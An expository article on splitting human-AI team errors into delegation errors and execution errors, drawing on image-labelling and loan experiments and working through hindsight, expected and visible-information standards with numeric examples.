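# Splitting human-AI team errors into delegation errors and execution errors

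## Two ways a human-AI team can get an item wrong

In much research on human-AI teams, a person and an AI share a set of items, such as pictures to label, loan applications to assess or flats to price, and one of the two answers each item. A wrong team answer can then have two sources. In a delegation error, the item went to the party less suited to it, and the other would have done better. In an execution error, the party that took the item got it wrong, and the other would have done no better. Changing who gets which item can fix delegation errors, but execution errors remain until the person or the AI gets better at answering.

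A human-AI team can misclassify a photograph of a poodle in either way. In *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) showed such photographs to people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each photograph appeared beside ten possible classes, including poodle, boxer and Siberian husky, with 13 example pictures for each class. Only one class was correct. The participant could click on a class or on a button that read "Delegate this question to the AI". If she delegated, the AI's answer counted as hers and she earned the payment if it was correct, but she never saw the answer.

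Suppose she keeps the photograph and picks "Siberian husky". If the AI would have picked "poodle", she should have pressed the button, and the team has made a delegation error. If the AI would have picked "boxer", the team would have got the item wrong even if she had pressed the button, so the mistake is an execution error. Now suppose she presses the button and the AI picks "Siberian husky". This is a delegation error if she would have recognised the poodle herself, and an execution error if she would have failed too. The AI misreads the photograph in both cases, so the label describes how the team got the item wrong, not which party performed badly. Classifying each item requires knowing what the other party would have answered, as well as the team's wrong answer.

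### Items, delegators and metaknowledge

An item is a single case, such as one photograph or one loan application. Sharing work between people and an AI is useful because people can hand over single items rather than the whole job. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) argue in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, the later and fuller account of the poodle experiment, that an AI that beats people on average may still do worse than they do on particular pictures, because it formed its decision rules from training data and people formed theirs in other ways. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) also study people who hand over individual instances of a decision task.

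The delegator is whoever or whatever decides which party answers an item. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) allows either a human or an AI to hand over a task or receive it, and Fügener and colleagues use the word "inversion" for when the AI delegates items to the person. Their AI gave each possible class a score, which can serve as an estimate of the chance that the class is right, and passed the picture to a human if the best score fell below a threshold. Inversion doesn't eliminate either kind of error. The AI hands over pictures it would have labelled correctly if the threshold is too high, and keeps pictures that people would have recognised if it is too low.

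The delegator can also be a fixed rule. In one condition of a later experiment, Fügener and colleagues had participants rate their certainty about each picture from 1 to 4. Every picture rated below 4 went to the AI automatically, so participants no longer chose which pictures to delegate.

In their account, a delegator most needs metaknowledge, the ability to judge which items one can answer correctly. They propose that a delegator who has it should do the job when certain of the answer and delegate otherwise. With perfect metaknowledge, the delegator can follow this rule without knowing anything about the other party. Keeping an item the delegator will certainly get right adds no errors, and neither does giving away an item the delegator will certainly get wrong, however poor the recipient. The team then fails only on items that both parties would get wrong.

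The guarantee weakens when certainty comes in degrees. A person who would label a kind of picture correctly six times in ten does worse by delegating it to an AI that would label it correctly only five times in ten, so when she is unsure, she also needs to know something about the AI's accuracy. Poor metaknowledge hurts the team both when she keeps pictures because she is wrongly sure of them and when she delegates pictures that she would have labeled correctly despite her doubts.

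### Delegation and advice

The button in the poodle experiment hid the AI's answer, which made the choice one of delegation rather than advice. A person who delegates hands the item over without seeing the AI's answer, while a person who receives advice sees the answer before deciding. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, treat advice as a common pattern, in which the AI recommends an action and the human keeps control of the final decision. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, studied delegation. In their experiments, German estate agents predicted the listing prices of flats, could leave any flat to an AI, and saw its predictions only after the experiment was over.

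A person deciding whether to delegate an item relies on her own sense of the item and what she knows of the AI's general record. Someone who receives the AI's advice can compare its answer with her own. If she thinks "poodle" and the AI answers "Siberian husky", she learns that at least one of them is wrong. If the answers agree, she doesn't have to choose between them. Guo and colleagues therefore use only items where the two answers differ to measure how often people follow an AI.

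Advice can also change the person's own answer. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?*, combined a mathematical model with experiments and a simulation, and found that people who worked with AI advice converged on similar responses. Their individual accuracy rose, but what they knew and the AI did not ("unique human knowledge") shrank. An answer given after advice therefore doesn't reliably show what the person would have answered alone, so sorting an advised team's errors requires collecting the person's answer before the advice is given. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also points out that a person and an AI that exchange information may settle on an answer neither had proposed when there are several classes to choose from.

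Writers draw this line in different places. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses "delegation" to mean accepting the AI's output instead of acting independently, and contrasts it with "consultation", in which the user gathers suggestions and keeps full control of the result. Under this definition, a programmer who accepts a line of code suggested by her editor has delegated. Fügener and colleagues would not count this as delegation, because their delegator chooses without information about the AI's solution to the item.

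### Why team accuracy is not enough

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in a preregistered meta-analysis. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that, on average, the human-AI teams in it did better than unaided people but significantly worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone. Where the AI was already superior, human involvement frequently lowered performance. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that studies showing teams outperform individual people have often not reported whether the teams also outperform the AI.

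Such averages show that something went wrong but not where. In the poodle experiment, participants who could press the delegate button labelled 74.0% of the pictures correctly. Two hypothetical teams could each get 74 out of 100 pictures right but differ in why they got the other 26 wrong. On 22 of Team A's errors, the other party would have been right, so allocating the pictures perfectly between the same person and AI would raise its score to 96. The other party would have been right on only 2 of Team B's errors, so perfect allocation would raise its score to 76. Training in delegation would therefore help Team B very little, and it needs a more accurate AI or a better-trained person.

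Even for Team A, the remedy depends on who handled the 22 pictures. If the person kept them, she should hand over more, and if she gave them away, she should hand over fewer. If they are a mixture, she delegates about as often as she should but picks the wrong pictures. How often people delegate can change without a matching change in how well they choose. In the mixed-effects models of *Enhancing AI Use*, an experiment on what to tell people about an AI, showing people the AI's certainty before they decided made them delegate more often, but the effectiveness of their delegation did not improve by a statistically significant amount.

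The same problem arises with advice. Guo and colleagues describe teams that do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow the AI too rarely. Yet when researchers examined individual items, they found that most of the lost performance came from people accepting wrong recommendations, which the usual definition counts as following the AI too often.

Both findings can hold at once. Suppose, for example, that an AI is right on 80 of 100 items and the person overrules it on ten. On eight of those she replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and on two she corrects a wrong answer. The team gets 74 right. She would have done better by always following the AI, yet she accepted 18 wrong recommendations and rejected only eight right ones. If she would have got most of those 18 wrong on her own too, changing how often she follows the AI would not fix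 those errors. They are execution errors, and designers who count them as over-reliance will try to fix the wrong problem.

Guo and colleagues share this concern about fixing the wrong problem, though they frame it in terms of beliefs. A person who misjudges how often the AI is right may only need to see its accuracy on test data. Someone who judges its accuracy correctly but still picks the wrong answer may need better incentives, a better display, or an interface that makes her stop and think.

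### Three conditions for productive delegation

For a team to beat its better member by handing items over, Fügener and colleagues set three conditions:

1. Complementary abilities exist. The person can answer some items that the AI cannot, and the AI some that the person cannot.
2. The delegator recognises them, chiefly by knowing which items are within its own reach.
3. The delegator carries out a sound delegation rule, so that the items do go to the better-suited party.

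*How Can Humans Work With Artificial Intelligence?*, an earlier summary of the research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, lists only two requirements: complementary skills, and work that goes to the party most competent to do it. Splitting the second requirement into recognition and rule is useful because a delegator can fail at one and manage the other. A person may know that she cannot tell dog breeds apart and still keep the poodle picture, out of pride or distrust of machines. Another may be eager to use the AI and follow a good rule exactly, but hand over the wrong pictures because she misjudges which ones she knows. Instruction or persuasion might correct the first person's mistake but would do little for the second, and the experiments of Fügener and colleagues suggest that most of their participants were like the second.

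*Knowing (Not) to Know* draws a similar distinction, using terms from psychology, between metacognitive monitoring, which produces a person's confidence in her own answer, and metacognitive control, which turns that confidence into a decision to go on or to delegate. In its example, a loan officer learns that an AI gives great weight to whether an applicant is a new client, which she had thought less important. She becomes less confident about new clients and leaves more of them to the AI. This helps the team if her judgement of new clients was weak, but if it was sound, she delegates cases that she would have got right.

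The case for the first condition rests partly on Polanyi's paradox, the idea that people know more than they can put into words. Fügener and colleagues reason that rules people cannot state are hard for an algorithm to copy exactly, even from large training sets, so some human knowledge should remain out of the AI's reach. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, because an AI can learn from labelled examples without stated rules, and with enough examples it might learn to do everything the person can. Complementarity therefore has to be checked for each task, and checked again as AI systems improve. Abilities were complementary in the poodle experiment, where some pictures were easy for people and hard for the AI, and others were the reverse.

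Delegation errors can still occur when the first condition fails. Suppose a person can label 60 pictures correctly, all of them among the 77 that an AI labels correctly. No division of the work can get more than 77 right, so the best allocation gives the AI everything. If the person keeps a picture and mislabels it when the AI had it right, that is a delegation error. The three conditions concern whether a team can surpass its better member, but bad delegation may leave the team below that member whether or not surpassing it was possible.

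The word "execution" can cause confusion. In Fügener and colleagues' third condition, the "execution of efficient delegation rules", it means following the rule by moving the item to the right party, not answering the item. The proud participant who keeps the poodle fails at execution in their sense, but if the AI would have recognised it, the result is a delegation error in this scheme.

### Other names, and other uses of these names

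"Delegation error" and "execution error" are not standard terms. Similar splits have other names. *Enhancing AI Use* separates delegation frequency from delegation effectiveness, Guo and colleagues separate reliance loss (from following the AI too often or too seldom) from discrimination loss (from following it on the wrong items), and von Zahn and colleagues separate monitoring from control. These pairs all subdivide the delegation side. Guo and colleagues, for instance, measure both losses relative to the best result anyone could reach by choosing between the two answers, so an item on which both answers are wrong adds to neither loss.

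Similar terms have quite different meanings elsewhere, mostly in work on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts "agentic delegation failures" into 23 categories, all of them things the agent did or failed to do against the user's expectations, such as ignoring a constraint or making up a tool call. These are closer to execution errors, though not the same, because the scheme leaves out cases where the model wasn't good enough for the task. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), one AI agent delegates to another, and delegation fails if it never happens, comes at the wrong time, or leaves out information the recipient needs. In one case, an agent passed on a testing task before creating the code branch that the test required. Such faulty handovers rarely arise in image classification, because the photograph contains everything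 the recipient needs. In longer tasks, they can make a well-chosen recipient fail, and whoever sorts the errors must then decide whether to count the failure as a delegation error or an execution error.

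## Classifying every item: the basic calculation

Sorting a team's errors requires four facts about each item: the correct answer, the person's answer, the AI's answer, and which of the two handled the item. These facts fit naturally in a table with one row for each pair of person and item, because one participant may recognise a photograph that another does not. In the poodle experiment, 154 people could delegate and each saw 100 photographs, so the table has 15,400 rows.

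In image classification, the correct answers come with the data. Fügener and colleagues, for example, took their photographs from ImageNet, a public collection that people had already labelled. In other tasks, researchers may have to wait for the correct answer, or may never get it. A bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and even then it has to wait.

Researchers can get the AI's answer to every item by running the model, no matter who handled the item. The one complication is that a model's answer may vary from run to run. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) put each question 20 times to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and treated the most frequent answer as the AI's. A user who asks once may get a different answer, so a log of the answer she received is better evidence where one exists.

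The person's answers are harder to get. A participant who delegated a photograph never chose a class for it, so nobody knows what she would have picked. Her missing answer matters only when the AI got the photograph wrong. The researcher then has to know whether she would have been right, which makes the error a needless delegation, or wrong as well, which makes it a shared failure. If the AI was right, there is no error to classify. If she kept the photograph, her answer is on file and the researcher can look up the AI's.

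### Three ways to recover the person's answer

The most direct way is to have the person answer every item before she decides who takes it. Each row then comes from one person on one occasion, and the researcher has nothing to estimate. Most advice studies already do something similar. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 collected the person's own answer before showing her the AI's.

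The drawback is that answering first can change whether someone delegates. One reason to delegate is to save effort, and someone who has already worked out an answer has little effort left to save. She has also had a chance to notice how unsure she is, which might make her better at delegating.

Advice tasks provide some evidence for such an effect. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and others in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's recommendation along with the question, while another predicted first and could then revise their answers. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. These results don't establish how answering first affects delegation, but they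 are a reason to check. A researcher could randomly assign some participants to choose without answering first, and compare how often the two groups delegate.

The drawback largely disappears when the AI delegates. For inversion, Fügener and colleagues had 146 people label all 100 pictures, then worked out which ones the AI would have handed to them. The AI's choice depended only on its own scores, so it didn't matter that the people had already answered. The drawback can return when a fixed rule delegates based on people's own certainty ratings. In the condition where low certainty automatically sent a picture to the AI, participants reported higher certainty regardless of the picture's difficulty, possibly to keep pictures for themselves.

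A second way is to have a separate group answer every item alone. The delegators then behave naturally, but the researcher learns how often people in general get an item right, not whether this delegator would have. Suppose ten people see the same picture of a poodle, and six of them know the breed. The other four delegate to the AI, which gets it wrong. Leaving lucky guesses aside, none of the four delegated needlessly. But a researcher who fills in their missing answers from a separate group that is right 60% of the time would count 2.4 needless delegations. This mistake grows as people get better at judging what they know, because those who delegate are then less likely than average to know the answer.

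Separate groups can also differ in ability. In the second study by Fügener and colleagues, participants who could delegate labelled 74.8% of pictures correctly. A sample from February 2021 labelled only 53.4% correctly in the same condition, a drop they connect with reports of poorer work on Mechanical Turk during the pandemic. They still used the solo answers from 2018 to rank the pictures by difficulty, which is reasonable if the same pictures are hard for both groups. Using those answers to estimate how the 2021 participants would have labelled the pictures they delegated would probably overstate how much they knew, and therefore how often they delegated needlessly. Researchers should recruit both groups from the same pool at the same time and assign people at random, as in the first study.

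Another difficulty is that pooling several people's answers can overstate the ability of the one person who will work with the AI. Xu and colleagues collected three to five human answers to each question. Individuals were right 43.5% of the time, but the majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The majority figure is the right one to use only if a panel will do the work.

The third way is to go back to the same person later and ask her about the items she delegated. This keeps her natural choices and her own abilities, but her later answer may not match the one she would have given at the time. She may have learned from the items in between, be tired, or take less care because the answer no longer earns anything. When she is guessing among ten classes, a second guess can also differ from the first by chance. Any feedback in the meantime spoils the method, so it would fail in a version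 of the poodle experiment in which participants saw their own answer, the AI's and the correct one after every picture.

It is also hard to choose when to ask "what would you have said?" If participants are asked right after each time they press the button, they soon learn that delegating saves them no work, and the design turns into the first one. Asking at the end avoids this but leaves more time for learning and fatigue to affect their answers. It also helps to ask about some items the AI got right, so that participants don't take the question as a hint that the AI was wrong.

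When the delegator is an AI or a fixed rule that ignores people's ratings, collecting every human answer first is clearly the best design. The choice is less clear for human delegators. Asking the same person at the end, with pay for correct answers, seems to preserve more of what the calculation needs than the other designs do. A separate group drawn at random from the same pool can show whether the late answers are unusually good or bad.

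### The hindsight identity

With the table complete, the researcher still needs a standard for deciding which party should have taken each item. The simplest is the hindsight standard, which judges the choice by which answers turned out to be correct. It divides the items into four groups:

- **Both parties right.** The team is right whoever takes the item.
- **Only the person right.** The team is right if she keeps the item. If she hands it over, the error is a needless delegation.
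- **Only the AI right.** The team is right if she hands the item over. If she keeps it, the error is a missed delegation.
- **Neither right.** The team is wrong whoever takes the item, and the error is a shared failure.

Every item falls into exactly one group, and each group produces at most one type of error. It follows that

team errors = shared failures + missed delegations + needless delegations.

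The same result comes out of a line of algebra, which is useful for anyone computing it from a spreadsheet. For each item, let h be 1 if the person's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, let a be the same for the AI, and let d be 1 if the item went to the AI and 0 if the person kept it. The team's error on the item is (1 − d)h + da. Splitting h into ha + h(1 − a), and a into ha + a(1 − h), turns this into

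ha + (1 − d)h(1 − a) + da(1 − h).

The first term is 1 for a shared failure, the second for a missed delegation, and the third for a needless one. Summing each term over all rows gives the three totals.

The first term does not contain d, so the number of shared failures depends on the two parties and the items, not on the delegator. This is also why execution errors are exactly the shared failures under the hindsight standard. If the other party was right, a better choice of party would have prevented the error, so execution errors are only those where both parties were wrong, whether or not their wrong answers match.

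Delegation errors are missed and needless delegations. The identity assumes that the team's final answer is always one party's own answer, which is true of delegation but not of every kind of teamwork. It also applies only under the hindsight standard. The expected standard classifies some of the same errors differently because it is based on which party was more likely to be right.

### A hundred items

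A hypothetical person and AI share 100 items. Both would be right on 55, only the person on 15, only the AI on 20, and neither on 10. Working alone, the person would get 70 right and the AI 75. The person delegates 30 items to the AI.

| Who would be right | Items | Kept | Handed over | Team right | Team wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 55 | 43 | 12 | 55 | 0 |
| Only the person | 15 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 needless delegations |
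| Only the AI | 20 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 missed delegations |
| Neither | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 shared failures |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 30 | 74 | 26 |

The team gets 74 right. Of its 26 errors, 16 are delegation errors and 10 are execution errors.

The table also shows why the team beats the person but not the AI. Handing over 30 items gained her nine that she would have got wrong and lost her five that she would have got right, raising her score from 70 to 74. Keeping the other 70 gained ten that the AI would have got wrong and lost 11 that it would have got right, so the team scored 74 instead of the 75 the AI would have scored alone.

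One way to judge how well she chose is to compare her with a delegator who hands over 30 items at random. On average, the AI would get 22.5 of those right, and the person would get 49 of the remaining 70 right, for a total of 71.5. The errors would still include ten shared failures, along with 14 missed delegations and 4.5 needless ones. Her choices therefore led to 2.5 more correct items than random handover would on average.

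All of that gain came from the items that only the AI could answer. She handed over 45% of them, compared with 30% of all items. She also handed over a third of the items that only she could answer, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance. This might happen if the items the AI gets wrong also feel difficult to her, even when she gets them right.

The other comparison is with the best allocation, the assignment of items to parties that gives the fewest errors. With hindsight, the person would keep the 15 items that only she can answer and hand the AI the 20 that only it can answer. The remaining 65 can go to either party. This allocation gets 90 right, leaving only the ten shared failures. The gap of 16 between 74 and 90 equals the number of delegation errors, as follows from the identity. The best allocation gets 18.5 more items right than random handover, and she gained 2.5 of those,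 or about 14%.

Under the best allocation, she could delegate anywhere from 20 to 85 items, depending on how many of the 65 she hands over. She delegated 30, which is within that range, so she could have reached 90 without changing how many she delegated. But she would have had to know in advance exactly which items each party would get right, which no real delegator does.

In this example, a researcher can calculate part of the split without the person's answers to the items she handed over. The 11 missed delegations are all items she kept, so both her answers and the AI's are available and the count is exact. The AI gave wrong answers to nine of the items she handed over. Without her answers to those nine, the number of needless delegations could be from zero to nine, and the total number of delegation errors from 11 to 20. Recovering those nine answers is enough to separate delegation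 errors from execution errors, but comparing her with random handover requires her accuracy on all 100 items.

### The same errors under other names

Advice studies record much the same patterns, using the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer. Raees and Papangelis set out three naming schemes, which they call the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views. Matched to the terms used here, the labels are:

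| | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed delegation | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Needless delegation | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Shared failure | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |

The match is close but not exact, since an advised person sees the AI's answer before settling on her own. The important difference between the traditional and appropriateness views is that only the traditional view counts shared failures as over-reliance. If the 100-item team had been an advice team with the same right and wrong answers, the traditional view would have counted 15 cases of over-reliance, five needless delegations and ten shared failures. The appropriateness view would have counted only the five needless delegations. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses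 "over-reliance" for errors like those five, so readers can't tell from the label alone which errors a study has included.

Items on which the two answers agree, which Guo and colleagues leave out when measuring reliance, are easy to classify. The answers are either both right or both wrong, so the choice of party cannot affect whether the final answer is correct.

Studies that use the appropriateness view usually report two ratios instead of counts. Schemmer and colleagues defined them in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas:

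- Relative AI reliance takes the items where the person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and gives the share on which she ended up right.
- Relative self-reliance takes the items where her first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, and gives the share on which she stayed right.

For the 100-item team, the equivalent figures are 9 out of 20 (45%) and 10 out of 15 (67%). The remaining 11 items in the first group are missed delegations, and the remaining 5 in the second are needless delegations. To convert published ratios into error counts, a reader also needs the size of each group. A relative AI reliance of 45% means 11 missed delegations if the first group has 20 items, but 110 if it has 200.

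### Why two accuracy figures are not enough

Published studies often give the person's accuracy and the AI's accuracy but not how often both were right on the same item. That missing figure decides how much delegation can achieve. The best allocation gets an item right whenever at least one party does, so

best allocation = person's accuracy + AI's accuracy − share of items that both get right.

The subtraction stops the shared successes from counting twice. In the example, 70 + 75 − 55 = 90.

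Now suppose we know only the total scores, 70 for the person and 75 for the AI. At one extreme, the AI gets right every item that the person gets right. Both are right on 70 items, only the AI on five and neither on 25, so the best allocation is to give everything to the AI and score 75. At the other extreme, their successes overlap as little as possible. Both are right on 45 items, only the person on 25 and only the AI on 30. At least one of them is right on every item, so the best allocation scores 100.

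The accuracy of the best allocation is at least the higher of the person's and the AI's separate accuracies. It is at most their sum, or 100% if the sum exceeds that. If the person is right on 30% of items and the AI on 40%, the best allocation is right on between 40% and 70%.

Adding the team's accuracy does not help much, as Teams A and B showed earlier. Suppose the members score 70 and 75 alone and the team scores 74. The team could have made as few as one delegation error, if the members' successes overlap completely, or as many as 26, if they overlap as little as possible.

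*Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* uses an invented set of 25 items on which the AI makes 13 errors and the person makes 15. If we knew only that the AI gets 12 right and the person 10, the best allocation could get anywhere from 12 to 22 right. But we also know that both are wrong on five of the items, so the best allocation gets 20 right.

The overlap can vary widely between real studies. In the poodle experiment, people alone averaged 71.7% accuracy and the AI 77.0%, and Fügener and colleagues report that the best combination of the two in hindsight would have reached 89.9%. These three figures determine the size of all four groups: both were right on 58.8% of pictures, only the person on 12.9%, only the AI on 18.2%, and neither on 10.1%. The hypothetical team above has similar proportions.

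The questions that Xu and colleagues used left less room for allocation to improve accuracy. They covered general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and spotting deception. The AI was right on 68.9% and the human majority on 49.9%. Those figures alone would allow the best allocation to reach up to 100%, but people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items. If that share applies to the same test questions as the accuracy figures, the best allocation would reach about 77.8%.

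Their data also allow a rough split of errors for a team whose delegator is a fixed rule. The rule compared confidence scores from the AI and the people to decide whose answer to use, and it got 69.3% right, 0.4 points above the AI alone. The published figures imply that its 30.7% error rate consists of about 22.2 points of shared failures and 8.5 points of delegation errors, so a perfect rule would have helped but left most of the errors.

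### When some errors cost more than others

So far, every error has counted the same. That suited the poodle experiment, where each correct label earned five cents, but it suits lending less well because a bank usually loses more by approving a loan that goes bad than by refusing a sound one.

Suppose the 100 items are loan applications, a wrong approval costs ten units and a wrong refusal costs one. The team's 26 errors might then look like this:

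| | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed delegations | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| Needless delegations | 4 | 1 | 5 | 41 |
| Shared failures | 2 | 8 | 10 | 28 |
| Total | 7 | 19 | 26 | 89 |

Needless delegations are 19% of the errors but 46% of their total weight. If all errors count equally, the person's main fault is keeping too many applications that the AI would have judged correctly, but when errors are weighted, it is delegating applications that she would have judged correctly herself. This conclusion depends on the weight given to a wrong approval. At a weight of three, the two types of delegation error have the same total, 13 each, and at higher weights needless delegations have the larger total. Researchers who weight errors should therefore state the weights and show where the conclusion would change.

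The weights change the totals but not the label of any of the 26 errors. Each application has only two possible decisions, one of which is right, so the best allocation in hindsight still gives the item to whichever party was right. Under the expected standard, the weights can also change who should take an item, because a small chance of a serious mistake may outweigh a larger chance of a minor one.

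When two wrong answers to the same item lead to different losses, the team's loss may be part execution error and part delegation error. Suppose a scan shows a malignant tumour, but the doctor would call it benign and the AI would report no tumour. The doctor's mistake leads to a follow-up appointment and a loss of three units, while the AI's mistake sends the patient home and leads to a loss of ten. If the doctor hands the scan to the AI, the team loses ten units, seven more than if the doctor had kept it. The item is still a shared failure, but three units of the loss come from execution and seven from delegation.

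In general, the team's loss on each item has two parts. The execution part is the smaller of the human's loss and the AI's loss, and the delegation part is the rest of the team's loss. When answers are either right or wrong and all errors count equally, this reduces to the earlier identity. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* uses the same minimum for the part of the loss that no choice between the two answers can remove.

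The rule also covers tasks in which no answer is exactly right. For example, a flat lists at €300,000, and the agent would have predicted €320,000 and the AI €290,000. If the agent makes the prediction instead of delegating it to the AI, it is off by €20,000. Of that, €10,000 is an execution loss, because the AI would have been off by that much too, and the other €10,000 is a delegation loss, because delegating would have avoided it.

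Measuring losses also keeps trivial delegation errors from looking serious. Guo and colleagues give the extreme case of a person and an AI whose answers are equally uninformative. Sending every item to the person has the same expected result as sending every item to the AI, so a delegator gains nothing by correcting how often she delegates.

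## Deciding who the wrong party was: outcomes or chances

A delegator can send an item to the party more likely to get it right, and that party can still fail where the other would have succeeded. The hindsight standard counts this as a delegation error, although she made the better choice and was unlucky.

Suppose that a person and an AI each have a 0.7 chance of being right on every item, independently of each other. Out of 100 items, on average, both are right on 49 (0.7 × 0.7), only the person on 21, only the AI on 21, and neither on nine. If the person keeps everything, the team makes 30 errors on average, of which 21 are missed delegations and nine are shared failures. If she hands over a random half, the average is still 30 errors, made up of 10.5 missed delegations, 10.5 needless ones and nine shared failures. Either way, the hindsight standard gives 21 delegation errors and a best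 allocation that scores 91, but the team could expect only 70 right answers however it divided the work, because both parties had the same chance of success on every item.

The same problem arises in routing, where a program decides which of several AI models should answer a question. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) compares the hindsight score with the best expected score of a router that must choose a model before seeing any answers. If the models succeed or fail independently, the gap on each question is the chance that the best model fails multiplied by the chance that at least one other succeeds. In the example above, that is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points.

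If the two parties' successes are correlated, the gap can be anything from 0 to 30 percentage points, depending on how often both succeed on the same case. Each party is still right 70% of the time, and the delegator has nothing to gain by choosing differently.

Luck can also affect which answer turns out to be correct. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes two loan applications with identical details. The AI recommends approving both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, following the AI was appropriate only for the first loan, though nobody could have told the applications apart. In a hypothetical set of 100 such applications, 70 borrowers will repay, the AI would approve everyone, and the person would refuse everyone. Giving every application to the AI is clearly the better policy, but judging by outcomes counts the 30 defaults as needless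 delegations and assumes the best allocation would get all 100 decisions right.

### The expected standard

Fok and Weld prefer to judge the choice by which party the delegator could expect to do better. They call this "strategy-graded" reliance, as opposed to "outcome-graded" reliance. To turn the idea into a split of errors, let p be the chance that the person gets an item wrong and q the chance that the AI does. As before, d is 1 if the item went to the AI and 0 if the person kept it. Then

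execution error = average of min(p, q)

delegation error = average of [(1 − d)p + dq − min(p, q)].

The execution part is the error rate that would remain if every item went to the party with the lower chance of error. The delegation part is the extra risk from sending items to the other party. The two parts add up to the team's expected error rate. If each party has a 0.3 chance of error on every item, execution error is 30% and delegation error is zero.

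The two standards can point to different main causes for the same team's errors. Suppose a person and an AI share 50 close-up photographs and 50 taken from a distance:

| | Close-ups | Distant shots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's chance of error | 10% | 40% | |
| AI's chance of error | 30% | 20% | |
| Kept by the person | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Handed to the AI | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Expected team errors | 7 | 14 | 21 |
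| Execution errors | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Delegation errors | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Better delegation could prevent six of the 21 errors. Under the hindsight standard, if the parties err independently within each type of photograph, 15.5 errors count as delegation errors and only 5.5 as shared failures. A manager who saw only the hindsight figures might spend the whole training budget on delegation, even though 15 errors would remain if every photograph went to the party more likely to get it right.

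Under the expected standard, a wrong answer from the right party is an execution error, even if the other party would have answered correctly. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and follows the AI, she has chosen well, even on the rare item where the AI is wrong.

The wrong party can also give the right answer. The person in the table handed ten close-ups to the AI, which is expected to get seven right. Those seven add nothing to the hindsight count, but she took the same unnecessary risk on all ten. The expected standard assigns each close-up 0.2 of a delegation error, the difference between the two parties' chances of being right, which makes two in all. Because every close-up gets the same fraction, the standard can't label individual mistakes. It attributes one of the three expected mistakes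 to execution and two to delegation, but the answers don't show which is which.

The result also depends on whose chances go into the formula. In the earlier example, ten people look at the same poodle, and six know the breed while four do not. Assume the AI has a 0.7 chance of recognising it. If a researcher gives each person the group's average chance of 0.6, the best allocation appears to be for all ten to delegate, with seven expected right answers. But if the six who know keep the picture and the other four delegate, the expected number rises to 8.8. The formula still gives 0.6 delegation errors, 0.1 for each of the six who kept the picture. If the researcher instead uses each person's own chance, which here is one or zero, the formula gives zero delegation errors.

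### What the delegator could see

Even the expected standard can be too strict, because it assumes the delegator knows both parties' chances on every item. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who sees only some features of each case. Cases that look the same to her form a "category", and she has to treat them all alike. For instance, a driver deciding whether to let the car drive itself may not know of a hidden driveway ahead.

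Suppose two photographs look equally clear to a person, who has a 70% chance of labeling either one correctly. One contains faint noise that she can't see but that affects the AI. The AI has a 95% chance of being right on the clean photograph and a 35% chance on the noisy one. Under the expected standard, she should hand over the clean photograph and keep the noisy one, for an average accuracy of 82.5%. But since she can't tell them apart, she can only compare her 70% with the AI's average of 65%, so she should keep both.

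This comparison gives a third standard, the visible-information standard, under which the correct choice is the party more likely to be right given what the delegator could see. Under this standard, execution error is the smaller of the two parties' average error rates within each category, averaged over all items. Delegation error is the rest of the team's expected error rate. If the person keeps both photographs, her expected error rate is 30%, all of it execution error. Under the expected standard, 12.5 of those 30 points would be delegation error, which is how much she could gain from better information, such as a warning about noise. An AI delegator could detect the noise itself, so under inversion the same allocation would contain 12.5 points of delegation error even by the visible-information standard.

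Researchers have to decide what counts as visible to the person delegating. Fok and Weld point out that a person who knows only the two parties' past records can do no better than give every item to the same party. A person who also sees the item can decide item by item, as a photographer does when she overrides automatic exposure in a snowy landscape. In advice tasks, the person sees the AI's answer too. Greenwood and colleagues also assume that the person knows which party does better in each category, perhaps from experience. A new user doesn't know this, so a researcher who applies the standard to her should say whether not knowing the AI's record excuses her.

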